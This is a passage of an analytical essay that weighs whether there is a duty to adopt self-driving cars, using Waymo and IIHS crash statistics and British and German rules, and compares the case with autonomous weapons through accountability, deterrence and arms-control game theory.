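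According to Sparrow and Howard, moral theories disagree about when to introduce self-driving cars. Consequentialists, who judge a policy by its overall results, would introduce them as soon as they reduced total deaths. Kantians, who emphasise what we owe to each individual, might wait until the cars were safer than most drivers, or even than the best one. Sparrow and Howard think governments should reason more like consequentialists about public health. They also expect the problem to be brief, because engineers who can build a car safer than the average driver should soon be able to build one safer than the best.

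### The German rules

In June 2017, a commission appointed by the German transport minister published twenty ethical rules for automated driving. The rules allow a government to license these systems only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The commission also said that introducing the technology may be ethically required. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises this position more strongly, describing automated driving as "an ethical imperative" once the balance of risks is positive.

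The commission also did not propose banning human driving, and it considered a legal obligation to use fully automated transport ethically questionable. One of its members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, told Just Auto that nobody should be forced to give up control of their car. The commission therefore places the duty on governments and manufacturers, while Sparrow and Howard also place it on the person who wants to drive.

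The commission's position is the easier one to defend while self-driving cars are scarce or expensive, because people can have a duty to use something only if they can get it. If the cars became cheap and available everywhere, it would be harder to justify putting a driver's wish to be in control above a cyclist's safety.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, covers 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, derived human crash rates from police records and estimates of how far people drove in the same areas. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, they found that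 Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

Waymo has since updated the figures on its website, using the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo reports a reduction of 82%.

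Some of that reduction depends on Waymo's adjustments. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that step, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which is reasonable for taxis that spend a lot of time downtown.

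In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, released an independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, analysed crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while people often don't report even quite serious crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

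Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. The table compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on the rates Teoh and colleagues calculated.

| | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate divided by human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with a known non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
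| Ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall 68% reduction is much too large to be chance. The mix of cities doesn't explain it either, because weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives 67%. But the last three intervals include 1, so Waymo may have been no better than people at avoiding those types of crash. Waymo's larger, more recent dataset shows a clear benefit for cyclists, with 9 injury crashes against an expected 65.

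Deciding which crashes people would report takes judgment, though Teoh and colleagues counted every uncertain case against Waymo. Both sets of results leave out motorways. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, which lowers Waymo's injury figures but not its overall crash rate. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, perhaps because the human figures also covered Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city.

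The human average also includes people who are drunk or texting. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that partly addresses this. It compares Waymo's taxis with people driving recent models, who make fewer claims than drivers overall. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group. In the imaginary town, a car this much safer than the average driver would also be safer than the ninety careful drivers. There is still no good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

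### Proving that fewer people die

Deaths are much harder to measure than crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

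Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but it hasn't met this test. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. This was a fatal crash involving a Waymo, though hardly anyone would blame the company for it. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its rate of deaths with that of human drivers.

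In the IIHS figures, there were no deaths in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars prevent injuries, but the evidence that they prevent deaths is mostly indirect. Cars that cause far fewer serious injuries probably kill fewer people too, although a rare software fault might cause no minor crashes and then kill several people at once.

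### What waiting costs

Nidhi Kalra also studied how safe self-driving cars should be before governments allow them. In 2017, she and David Groves compared 500 scenarios in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. The scenarios covered three policies, which let the public use the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios over fifteen years, and in every scenario over thirty. The immediate gain is modest. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and cars that are 10% safer take over a fifth of the driving, 800 fewer people die each year. The bigger gain comes later, under the model's assumption that the cars improve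 faster when there are more of them on the road to learn from.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while they accept the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait until the cars are perfect. Each year's delay also has victims, even if nobody can name the people a safer car would have saved.

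But the policy requires somebody to know that the cars are 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock's method shows how hard that would be. If H is the human death rate and λ the cars' lower rate, the distance needed to show the difference with 95% confidence is roughly:

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

Showing that self-driving cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 22 billion miles of driving, or a thousand years for a fleet of a hundred cars. A regulator could detect a difference in injuries much sooner, because they are about seventy times as common as deaths, but would still need over 300 million miles. In practice, a government that aimed for cars 10% safer than human drivers might approve some that were 10% more dangerous.

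The model's most important assumption is that cars improve faster once the public is using them. If engineers could improve them as quickly through simulation and supervised test drives, waiting would do less harm. Early crashes can also delay adoption. Teoh and colleagues say that two were enough to damage public confidence and shut down entire programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

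Early deployment also raises a question of fairness, because developers learn from crashes that hurt people now, while most of the benefit goes to people on the road years later. That is easier to justify if the early cars already reduce everyone's risk than if they are more dangerous at first and planners hope to make up for it afterwards. Waymo's taxis already appear to be much more than 10% safer than human drivers, so using them doesn't require accepting more danger now in exchange for safety later.

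### Deciding in advance who is responsible

If a driverless car injures someone, there may be no driver to blame. Sparrow and Howard observe that all cars running the same software effectively have the same driver, so the engineering team is responsible for their accidents, "ethically if not legally". The German commission wanted it to always be clear whether the human or the computer was driving.

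Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on the road only if a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. If the car then runs a red light, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for it. That person is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and must take over if the car gives proper warning. If a vehicle needs nobody in the driving seat, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

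Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The company and its managers can face prosecution if they conceal or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Inspectors investigate incidents to learn what went wrong, without assigning blame. Under a separate 2018 law, the victim can claim from the car's insurer without first having to find the fault in the software. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

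The Act also sets a higher standard than the average human driver. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes a car that is only safer than an average lowered by drunk drivers. But Parliament did not say how to measure such drivers' crash rate, and the missing mileage data make that difficult.

Most of this is still untested. In 2025 the government said that companies could start small pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026, and that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

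As with weapons, such rules don't guarantee that somebody is morally to blame for every death. If a well-tested car kills a child because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, there might be no one to punish. Most people seem willing to accept this if the cars prevent many other deaths and companies can't hide faults they know about.

### When there is a duty

The case for a duty to use self-driving cars is strongest where their safety can be compared with a measured human baseline for the same kind of driving. Waymo has such a baseline for ordinary streets in a handful of American cities with little snow. Its results there are weak evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Minnesota winter, and no evidence of how safely another company's cars would drive.

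The public also needs to be able to check the results, because a government can hardly have a duty to permit a car whose safety record it can't see. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data. They counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, but without enough mileage data they couldn't tell whether the crash rate was high or low. American regulators also found that Cruise had failed to report the 2023 accident fully. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

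As the British law suggests, having an accountable company matters because a self-driving car's software changes constantly. A good safety record is reassuring only if someone is accountable for later updates.

Finally, the people exposed to the danger should share the benefit. A car that protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians might reduce total deaths, but the pedestrians could reasonably object. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, so people who never take its taxis also benefit. They can also influence policy. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, city supervisor Jackie Fielder asked for a residents' vote on whether to allow driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

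The benefit to everyone else depends partly on what the taxis replace. If Waymo's crash rate is 80% lower than that of human drivers, each human-driven mile would have to be replaced by more than five Waymo miles before crashes increased. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars led to more crashes overall, which isn't quite the right calculation. But a taxi ride that replaces a train journey adds a little danger to the streets from the first mile, however good the software is.

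If all these conditions hold, a city would plausibly be wrong to ban the cars without a strong reason. It is harder to show that individuals currently have a duty to use them. Someone who has been drinking and can call a driverless taxi clearly shouldn't drive, but the same is true if the taxi has a human driver. A sober, careful driver who can't afford a robotaxi every morning has a fair excuse, though it will weaken as prices fall.

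## Where the comparison between cars and weapons holds and fails

Someone who thinks a city would be wrong to ban very safe driverless taxis may still want to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls this a double standard. His parity argument is that almost every objection to the weapons also applies to the cars, so we should either welcome both or reject both. He claims only that people who look forward to self-driving cars need a better reason for opposing autonomous weapons, not that armies ought to use them.

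An objection can apply to both cars and weapons but be decisive only against the weapons, if they do less good or if the problem is worse in their case. Heart damage, for example, is an objection to both a cancer drug and a baldness cure, but doctors sensibly accept it only in the cancer drug. So the fact that an objection applies to both cars and weapons is not enough to show that we must accept both or reject both.

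### Objections that apply to both

Dombrovszki is mostly right that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons raise the same problem of responsibility. Whether a weapon destroys a village by mistake or a car kills a cyclist, the machine is the wrong kind of thing to blame, and the people behind it may have been unable to foresee what it would do. The same code could even be used in both, if an army bought driving software for its armoured vehicles without the programmers knowing. Yet he observes that philosophers who write about cars usually try to solve the problem, while those who write about weapons tend to treat it as a reason for a ban.

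In 2007 Sparrow thought it unfair to blame programmers for what a learning weapon does, but in 2017 he and Howard held a self-driving car's engineers responsible for its accidents. He can reconcile the two positions because the weapon he had imagined was sophisticated enough to have motives of its own, and the car isn't. By the same reasoning, the engineers and officers behind today's much simpler weapons are responsible too. Britain has dealt with much of the practical problem of assigning responsibility for cars by making one company answer for how each car drives, and a government could similarly name a senior official to answer for each type of weapon.

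The complaint that nobody can write morality down as rules also applies to cars. A car may have to obey a police officer instead of the traffic lights, or decide whether it is sensible to go slightly over the speed limit. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) gives a mathematical version of the complaint. It sets a machine a series of trolley problems, in which someone has to decide whom a runaway trolley will hit. In the hardest one, the machine can choose correctly only if it can predict whether another computer program will ever stop, and logicians have proved that no program can do that in every case. But this theorem applies to all computers, including those in taxis as well as drones. People can't solve the problem in every case either, and Waymo's cars have driven more safely than people without solving it.

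Driving requires less moral judgment than Dombrovszki suggests. He thinks software for city traffic is no easier to write than software that distinguishes combatants from civilians. But a car should avoid hitting anyone, so its software doesn't have to identify the person at a crossing. A weapon that targets people has to identify them and determine whether they are fighting, fleeing or surrendering.

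Hacking may be a bigger worry with cars. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* describes a scenario in which somebody alters the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turns them into weapons. Dombrovszki adds that a faulty or hacked weapon would probably hurt only soldiers, because armies would use it only in militarised zones. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows that this is optimistic. A stolen weapon is also ready to kill immediately, while a hacker has to find a way to kill with a car.

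Dignity is the main objection to autonomous weapons that doesn't apply to self-driving cars, and Dombrovszki sets it aside in a note. According to Human Rights Watch, autonomous weapons could not respect human dignity even if they protected human life adequately, because they can't fully appreciate what a life is worth. But when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and runs her over, neither a person nor a machine has decided that she should die. The difference also fits the view of Skerker and colleagues that when soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, they give it up only to other people. Pedestrians haven't given up that right to anyone, so a car's owner has no permission to kill them that she could wrongly pass on to the car. A person can therefore consistently object to the weapons on grounds of dignity and welcome the cars, although the objection may not outweigh many lives.

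### When the machine works as intended

Killing someone is a failure for a self-driving car but usually the intended result for a weapon, and even a perfect weapon would still kill its legitimate targets. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018) describes the potential harm from AI built to kill as much more pressing than self-driving accidents.

Dombrovszki replies that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so we should compare road deaths only with the deaths of people the weapon should have spared. He also says a just army would use the machine to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner, which are good purposes too.

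The comparison between cars and weapons holds only if the war is just. A safer taxi ride is an improvement wherever the passengers are going. An invader's weapon might hit only soldiers, but those soldiers are defending their country. If people fighting for an unjust cause have no right to kill even soldiers, all of the invader's attacks on them are wrong, however good the software is.

Dombrovszki anticipates the complaint that many wars are unjust. He answers that ethical rules always assume people will mostly follow them, and that nobody would legalise theft because thieves exist. A ban on autonomous weapons would also need people to obey it. This is a fair defence of having rules about how to use the weapons, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to build or export them, because the government has to consider who will end up using them and whether those users will follow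 the rules.

### An enemy who wants the machine to fail

Almost everybody on a road wants the car to detect them. Cyclists wear bright jackets, but soldiers wear camouflage.

Dombrovszki grants that camouflage and uncertainty are normal in war. He says this doesn't affect distinction, because everyone wants combatants and non-combatants to be easy to tell apart. Civilians do want this, but guerrillas, who survive by looking like civilians, don't, and neither does a regular soldier driving to the front in a plumber's van. One technical aid he suggests is a transponder, which broadcasts a signal identifying whoever carries it. If transponders stopped drones from attacking civilians, enemy fighters would want them too.

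Cars have opponents too. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which annoyed other drivers but did little other harm. A weapon can also hold fire when its confidence is low, but an enemy who learns what lowers its confidence can then disarm it at will. The army will then be tempted to make the weapon less cautious.

As the Marines with their cardboard box showed, people can deceive a weapon, which makes its past performance a less reliable guide to how it will perform in future. Waymo's results from one year help predict the next because pedestrians aren't looking for ways to fool its cars.

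### Deaths that nobody counts

Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that human driving kills about a million people a year. Other estimates are somewhat higher, but nobody seriously disputes the scale. In a country with working institutions, a road death leads to a police report and usually an insurance claim, and everyone agrees that the death was bad. No comparable figure exists for wrongful attacks in war.

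The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They reported in 2017 that about one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those strikes may have been lawful, because an attack that kills civilians can still be proportionate. But it is very hard to establish that a machine has cut wrongful attacks from 10% to 5% when an army and outside investigators disagree by a factor of thirty about how often strikes kill civilians.

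Autonomous weapons could make mistakes easier to count, since a machine can record everything its sensors detect. But the record would also include the machine's own labels, which could be wrong. If it mistook a bread van for an ammunition truck, it would log a successful attack, and someone would still have to inspect the van to find the error. The army would also own the log. Independent investigators could correct some of these problems if armies gave them access and the fighting allowed it.

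The public may pay too much attention to the mistakes of self-driving cars, but that attention also makes a robotaxi's crashes hard to hide. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) observes that we treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human, though he expects this to change as we get more experience of such accidents.

### Who gets the benefit

A person who never takes a driverless taxi still benefits if fewer cars hit pedestrians, but carmakers can also shift danger from passengers onto other people. According to Nautilus, a Mercedes-Benz executive reportedly said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. The company backed away from that position after people complained about luxury cars running over bystanders. Those complaints were hard to ignore because the bystanders were also potential customers and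 voters, while villagers who live near a military target in a foreign country are usually neither.

A supporter of the weapons can rightly answer that if the army is going to attack anyway, the villagers gain the most from a machine that makes fewer mistakes. The army's own civilians may gain too if it is defending them. But pedestrians face traffic with or without robotaxis, so a safer driver nearly always helps them, while a lower error rate doesn't help a village that the army would otherwise have left alone.

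### Recalls and military secrets

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended the company's permits and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. An army usually has no outside regulator with that kind of power. If its drones tended to mistake tractors for rocket launchers, it would probably classify the fact, partly to avoid embarrassment but also for a good military reason, since an enemy who knew could use old tractors as decoys.

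Armies do withdraw dangerous equipment, but they face much less pressure to do so when a fault kills only foreign civilians. The US military grounded its Osprey aircraft for three months after one crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight of its own airmen. The Patriot's errors in 2003 also killed American and British airmen, whose governments had strong reason to investigate.

Cruise also tried to hide its failure, so secrecy isn't unique to the military. A government could reduce military secrecy by giving inspectors with security clearance the authority to examine a weapon's errors and ground it, without telling the enemy what they found.

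### More journeys and more strikes

Müller points out that technology makes some things easier to do, so people do them more often. If driverless taxis are cheap, people will make journeys they would otherwise have skipped. But people want to make only a limited number of journeys, and at Waymo's crash rates, driving would have to increase several times over before the total number of crashes rose. An army whose machines make half as many mistakes per attack loses the whole benefit if it doubles its attacks, which it could do in a single offensive.

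Governments might also start more wars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of human troops. No country has yet fought a war mainly with autonomous weapons, so this is largely a forecast.

Dombrovszki replies, much as Riesen does, that this worry applies to other military technology too. He points out that gunpowder, steam-powered warships and nuclear weapons also gave some states an advantage that might have tempted them into unjust wars. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that robots might do more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions, so the overall effect on casualties is unclear.

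Dombrovszki's reply compares autonomous weapons with other weapons rather than with cars, which don't make governments more willing to invade other countries. Nuclear weapons are also an odd example, because nearly every country has joined a treaty to stop them from spreading.

### The car that must choose whom to hit

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hoped that their argument about killing for the right reasons would not count against self-driving cars. But a car may also have to decide who dies. Suppose a lorry drops its load in front of a driverless taxi, which can't stop in time and can only steer towards one pedestrian or another. Like an autonomous weapon, the taxi would not choose between them for moral reasons.

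Dombrovszki explains that those who reject the comparison think two differences are together enough to separate cars from weapons. They say that people build cars for a peaceful purpose, so deadly choices aren't part of a car's everyday use, and that a car would face such choices only rarely, while a weapon would make them continuously.

Dombrovszki objects that only accidental killings of non-combatants should count, because combatants are legitimate targets, and that the difference in frequency is then slight. This misses the point of the argument about reasons, which also covers lawful killings. The racist soldier in the argument's example shoots only enemy soldiers. If killing without a moral reason is bad in itself, every killing by an autonomous weapon counts toward the frequency.

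His other, better reply is that in an army it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intention, since they are responsible for what their soldiers do. A car's programmers can likewise have good reasons for how they tell it to behave in an emergency. But if the reasons of the people in charge are enough, the argument doesn't rule out autonomous weapons either. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, concludes that the argument is unsound.

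If the argument is sound, it matters a great deal that driverless cars rarely have to choose between victims, while a weapon that hunts people makes this kind of choice every time it attacks. If driverless cars replaced all American drivers and cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 8,000, and one in a hundred of the remaining deaths involved a real choice between victims, the cars would make 80 such choices a year and prevent 32,000 deaths. Purves and his colleagues accept that other reasons can outweigh their objection, so it would hardly count against the cars.

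That is only a difference of degree, and they concede that it may not support a firm moral distinction. In that case, they say, any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard, which perhaps no autonomous system could meet. But if a city banned self-driving taxis for failing to meet that standard, more of its people would die.

A firmer difference is in how the two machines may choose between people. The German ethics commission's rules forbid a car to distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. Engineers can follow this rule by making the car brake as hard as it can and swerve only into empty space. This may be why Müller thinks trolley problems about cars add nothing new to ethics or to programming. A weapon that targets people can't treat them all alike, because it has to pick out some of them by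 what they are or seem to be doing.

### From missiles to individual people

A gun that shoots down missiles is the weapon most like a car. When it works, it destroys an object and may save everyone nearby, so it kills mainly when something goes wrong. It protects the ship's crew or the town behind it, though passing aircraft bear some of the risk. The enemy decides how many missiles to fire, so a cheaper gun doesn't directly lead to more attacks. A government that feels safe behind its defences may still take more risks elsewhere. Attackers use decoys mainly to get their missiles through, not to make the gun hit an airliner.

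Human crews don't always set a high standard. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said its operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile. Software could make the same mistake, so the case for automation is much stronger where there are no civilian or friendly aircraft nearby. Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged.

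A drone that searches a town for one man is among the weapons least like a car, because it must tell him apart from everyone else, whereas a self-driving taxi needs to recognise only that the residents are people. Suppose the town has 50,000 residents and the drone eventually sees them all. Its face recognition always recognises the man, but it mistakes one other person in 10,000 for him. On average it will match him and five other people, so most of its matches will be wrong. If he has left town, all of them will be wrong.

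The other differences also count against the drone. The man will try to hide, his neighbours may not benefit from the attack, and the army may never learn whom it killed. Few such attacks have to happen within seconds, so a person could usually check the match first. Weapons that hunt tanks in empty countryside fall between these cases. A tank is much easier to recognise than a particular man, and fewer civilians are nearby, but it has people inside who will also try to deceive the weapon.

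### The conditions for a duty to automate

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that driving an ordinary car will become wrong once self-driving cars prove as safe and reliable as people expect, are on general sale, and cost about as much as other cars. It adds that, after a certain period, governments would be justified in banning the sale of ordinary cars. Sparrow and Howard emphasise safety for third parties. Both lists can be short because they leave out conditions that cars easily meet, such as that the passengers aren't trying to kill anyone, but we have to state these conditions for weapons.

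In the table, "cars" means driverless taxis in cities where they already have a good record. "Missile defence" means a system that protects a ship or base when no other aircraft are nearby, and "anti-personnel weapons" means weapons that choose which people to attack.

| Condition | Cars | Missile defence | Anti-personnel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine makes fewer serious mistakes than the best available alternative | Yes for injuries, probably for deaths | Probably, when there are too many missiles for a crew | No good public evidence |
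| People can get it at a reasonable cost | Only in some cities | Yes, for many armed forces | The drones are cheap, but reliable recognition isn't available |
| The task itself is legitimate | Nearly always | Usually | Only if the target is lawful, and on some views only in a just war |
| Past results are a good guide to future ones | Mostly | Partly, because attackers adapt | No, because targets disguise themselves |
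| Outsiders can check the errors | Yes, if the company publishes enough | Rarely | Hardly ever |
| The people at risk also benefit | Mostly | Usually | Only if they would otherwise face a worse attack |
| An independent body can withdraw it | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Extra use won't cancel the gain | Probably | Probably, since the enemy fires the missiles | Doubtful |
| A person can't make the decision as safely | Apparently | Often, because there is too little time | Usually false, because a person has time to check |

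Not every condition is always necessary. A captain who has five seconds to save her crew doesn't have to wait for outsiders to inspect the gun's record. Insisting on inspection is more reasonable when the army has time to use a safer method. For anti-personnel weapons, governments could come closer to meeting several of the conditions by publishing trials, admitting inspectors and limiting the number of attacks. Targets could still disguise themselves, however, and in most cases a person would still have time to look at a target's face before the drone attacked.

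## Refusing alone and refusing together

An army can refrain from using autonomous weapons because its government has given them up, or because a treaty bans every army from using them. The duty-to-use argument is strongest against a government that refuses alone. If the enemy keeps the weapons, that government's people may die because it refused. Under a treaty, the enemy gives them up too, or at least promises to. A government could therefore be wrong to give up the weapons alone even if it would be right to do so under a treaty.

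### Preventing an invasion

Trae Stephens and Katherine Boyle argue against refusing these weapons in *The moral case for AI weapons* (Washington Post, 7 July 2026). They say weapons that find their own targets can save lives when more drones and missiles are heading for a city than its defenders can aim at one by one. They add that a small country can deter a larger neighbour from invading if it has enough weapons to make the invasion look hopeless, and that autonomous drones could help because they don't need a pilot each.

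Both authors have money at stake. Stephens co-founded Anduril with Palmer Luckey, and Boyle is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company. Their financial interest, like Luckey's, is a reason to check their factual claims against other sources, but their argument could still be right.

Air defence is the easier example because hardly anyone wants to ban it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, leaves missile defence out of his objections in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* because its targets are missiles, not people. Using autonomous weapons to deter invasion is more controversial. The argument for it also differs from Arkin's case for robots, because deterrence can work even if machines are no better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

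Suppose a country has a 10% chance of being invaded in the next decade, and an invasion would kill 50,000 civilians. Autonomous drones would halve that chance. But they are worse than soldiers at recognising civilians, so if an invasion came anyway, they would kill 5,000 more. Expected deaths would still fall from 5,000 (10% of 50,000) to 2,750 (5% of 55,000). The drones would be worth having even if they lowered the chance of invasion only from 10% to 9%.

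That makes the argument powerful, but a little too easy to use. Nobody can measure whether a weapon has lowered the chance of an invasion from 10% to 9% or left it unchanged, in which case the drones cause 500 more deaths. Someone could make the same calculation for nerve gas, which nearly every government has agreed to give up. Deterrence can also help an aggressor, because a government that has seized part of its neighbour's territory can use cheap drones to keep it.

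### Two neighbours and a treaty

The neighbour may also get the same drones. *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a Washington Examiner article by an opponent of these weapons, explains why many people think America can't disarm alone. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither armed. They conclude that America should look for the most moral way to deploy the weapons. But a prisoner's dilemma is also the standard reason for wanting an agreement that binds both sides.

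The table gives an invented example with two countries, North and South. The numbers are innocent people each country loses over ten years, in thousands.

| | North refuses | North deploys |
|---|---|---|
| South refuses | South 2, North 2 (total 4) | South 15, North 3 (total 18) |
| South deploys | South 3, North 15 (total 18) | South 6, North 6 (total 12) |

If only one of two countries has AI weapons, it is tempted to attack. If both have them, they partly deter each other, but crises are more dangerous and any wars they fight are worse.

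Once North has deployed, South loses 15,000 people by refusing and 6,000 by deploying. Refusing is worse even if South's government cares equally about everyone, because the two countries' combined losses rise from 12,000 to 18,000. If a treaty gets both countries to refuse, their combined losses are 4,000. South's government would therefore be right to sign the treaty, even though it would be wrong to refuse alone.

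Now suppose both have signed, but there is a probability q that North is cheating. South's expected losses, in thousands, are:

- if South keeps to the treaty: 2(1 − q) + 15q = 2 + 13q
- if South deploys: 3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q

Keeping to the treaty means fewer deaths in South only if q is below 10%, so quite a small suspicion could wreck the agreement. If South counts the dead of both countries, the totals are 4 + 14q for keeping to the treaty and 18 − 6q for deploying, and keeping to it is better until q reaches 70%. Between 10% and 70%, South's government has to choose between fewer deaths among its own citizens and fewer deaths overall. The combined totals assume that South would attack if South alone had the weapons. A government that knows it would never attack can deploy with a clearer conscience, but North has no way to check that South wouldn't.

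Inspections would let South tolerate a higher q, about 36% if they caught North cheating early enough for South to catch up in 80% of cases. They matter even more if a country can gain by cheating. In the table, a country that trusts its neighbour has no reason to cheat, because it loses 3 by deploying alone and only 2 if both refuse. If a quick victory cut the loss from deploying alone to 1, the example would become a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating would then be worse than refusing only if inspectors caught it more than one time in five, since a cheat who is caught ends up in an arms race and loses 6.

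For autonomous weapons, inspections like this would be hard to design. A drone that needs a pilot and one that chooses its own targets may be the same aircraft with different software, and an army could install the other version in an afternoon. Rules about use would be easier to check because wrecks can hold evidence, such as the missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia, but that evidence appears only after an attack. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed the 40 countries that wanted new law and noted that China supported limits only on use. A ban only on use would let every army stockpile the weapons and decide later whether to use them.

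Refusing alone doesn't always lead to disaster. In 1969 Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. According to Russell, Nixon had become convinced that they would ultimately make the country less secure. Scientists had warned his predecessor that such weapons would become cheap and widespread. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. But America still had nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see what it would have gained from a germ arsenal of its own.

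So the cost of refusing alone depends on the weapon. A country that gives up automatic missile defence by itself leaves its cities exposed. One that gives up drones that hunt individual people still has soldiers, artillery and piloted drones. This means refusing alone is most clearly wrong for the weapons that few people want to ban. (A company that refuses alone, as Anthropic did in February, has a smaller version of the problem, because a competitor may supply what it won't.)

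### More wars, and more people able to fight them

Russell thinks both sides in the UN talks have paid too much attention to whether machines hit the right targets. Comparing the machines' accuracy with people's assumes that armies will use them much as they use piloted drones today. Even accurate machines could lead to far more civilian deaths if different groups use them, more often and for different purposes.

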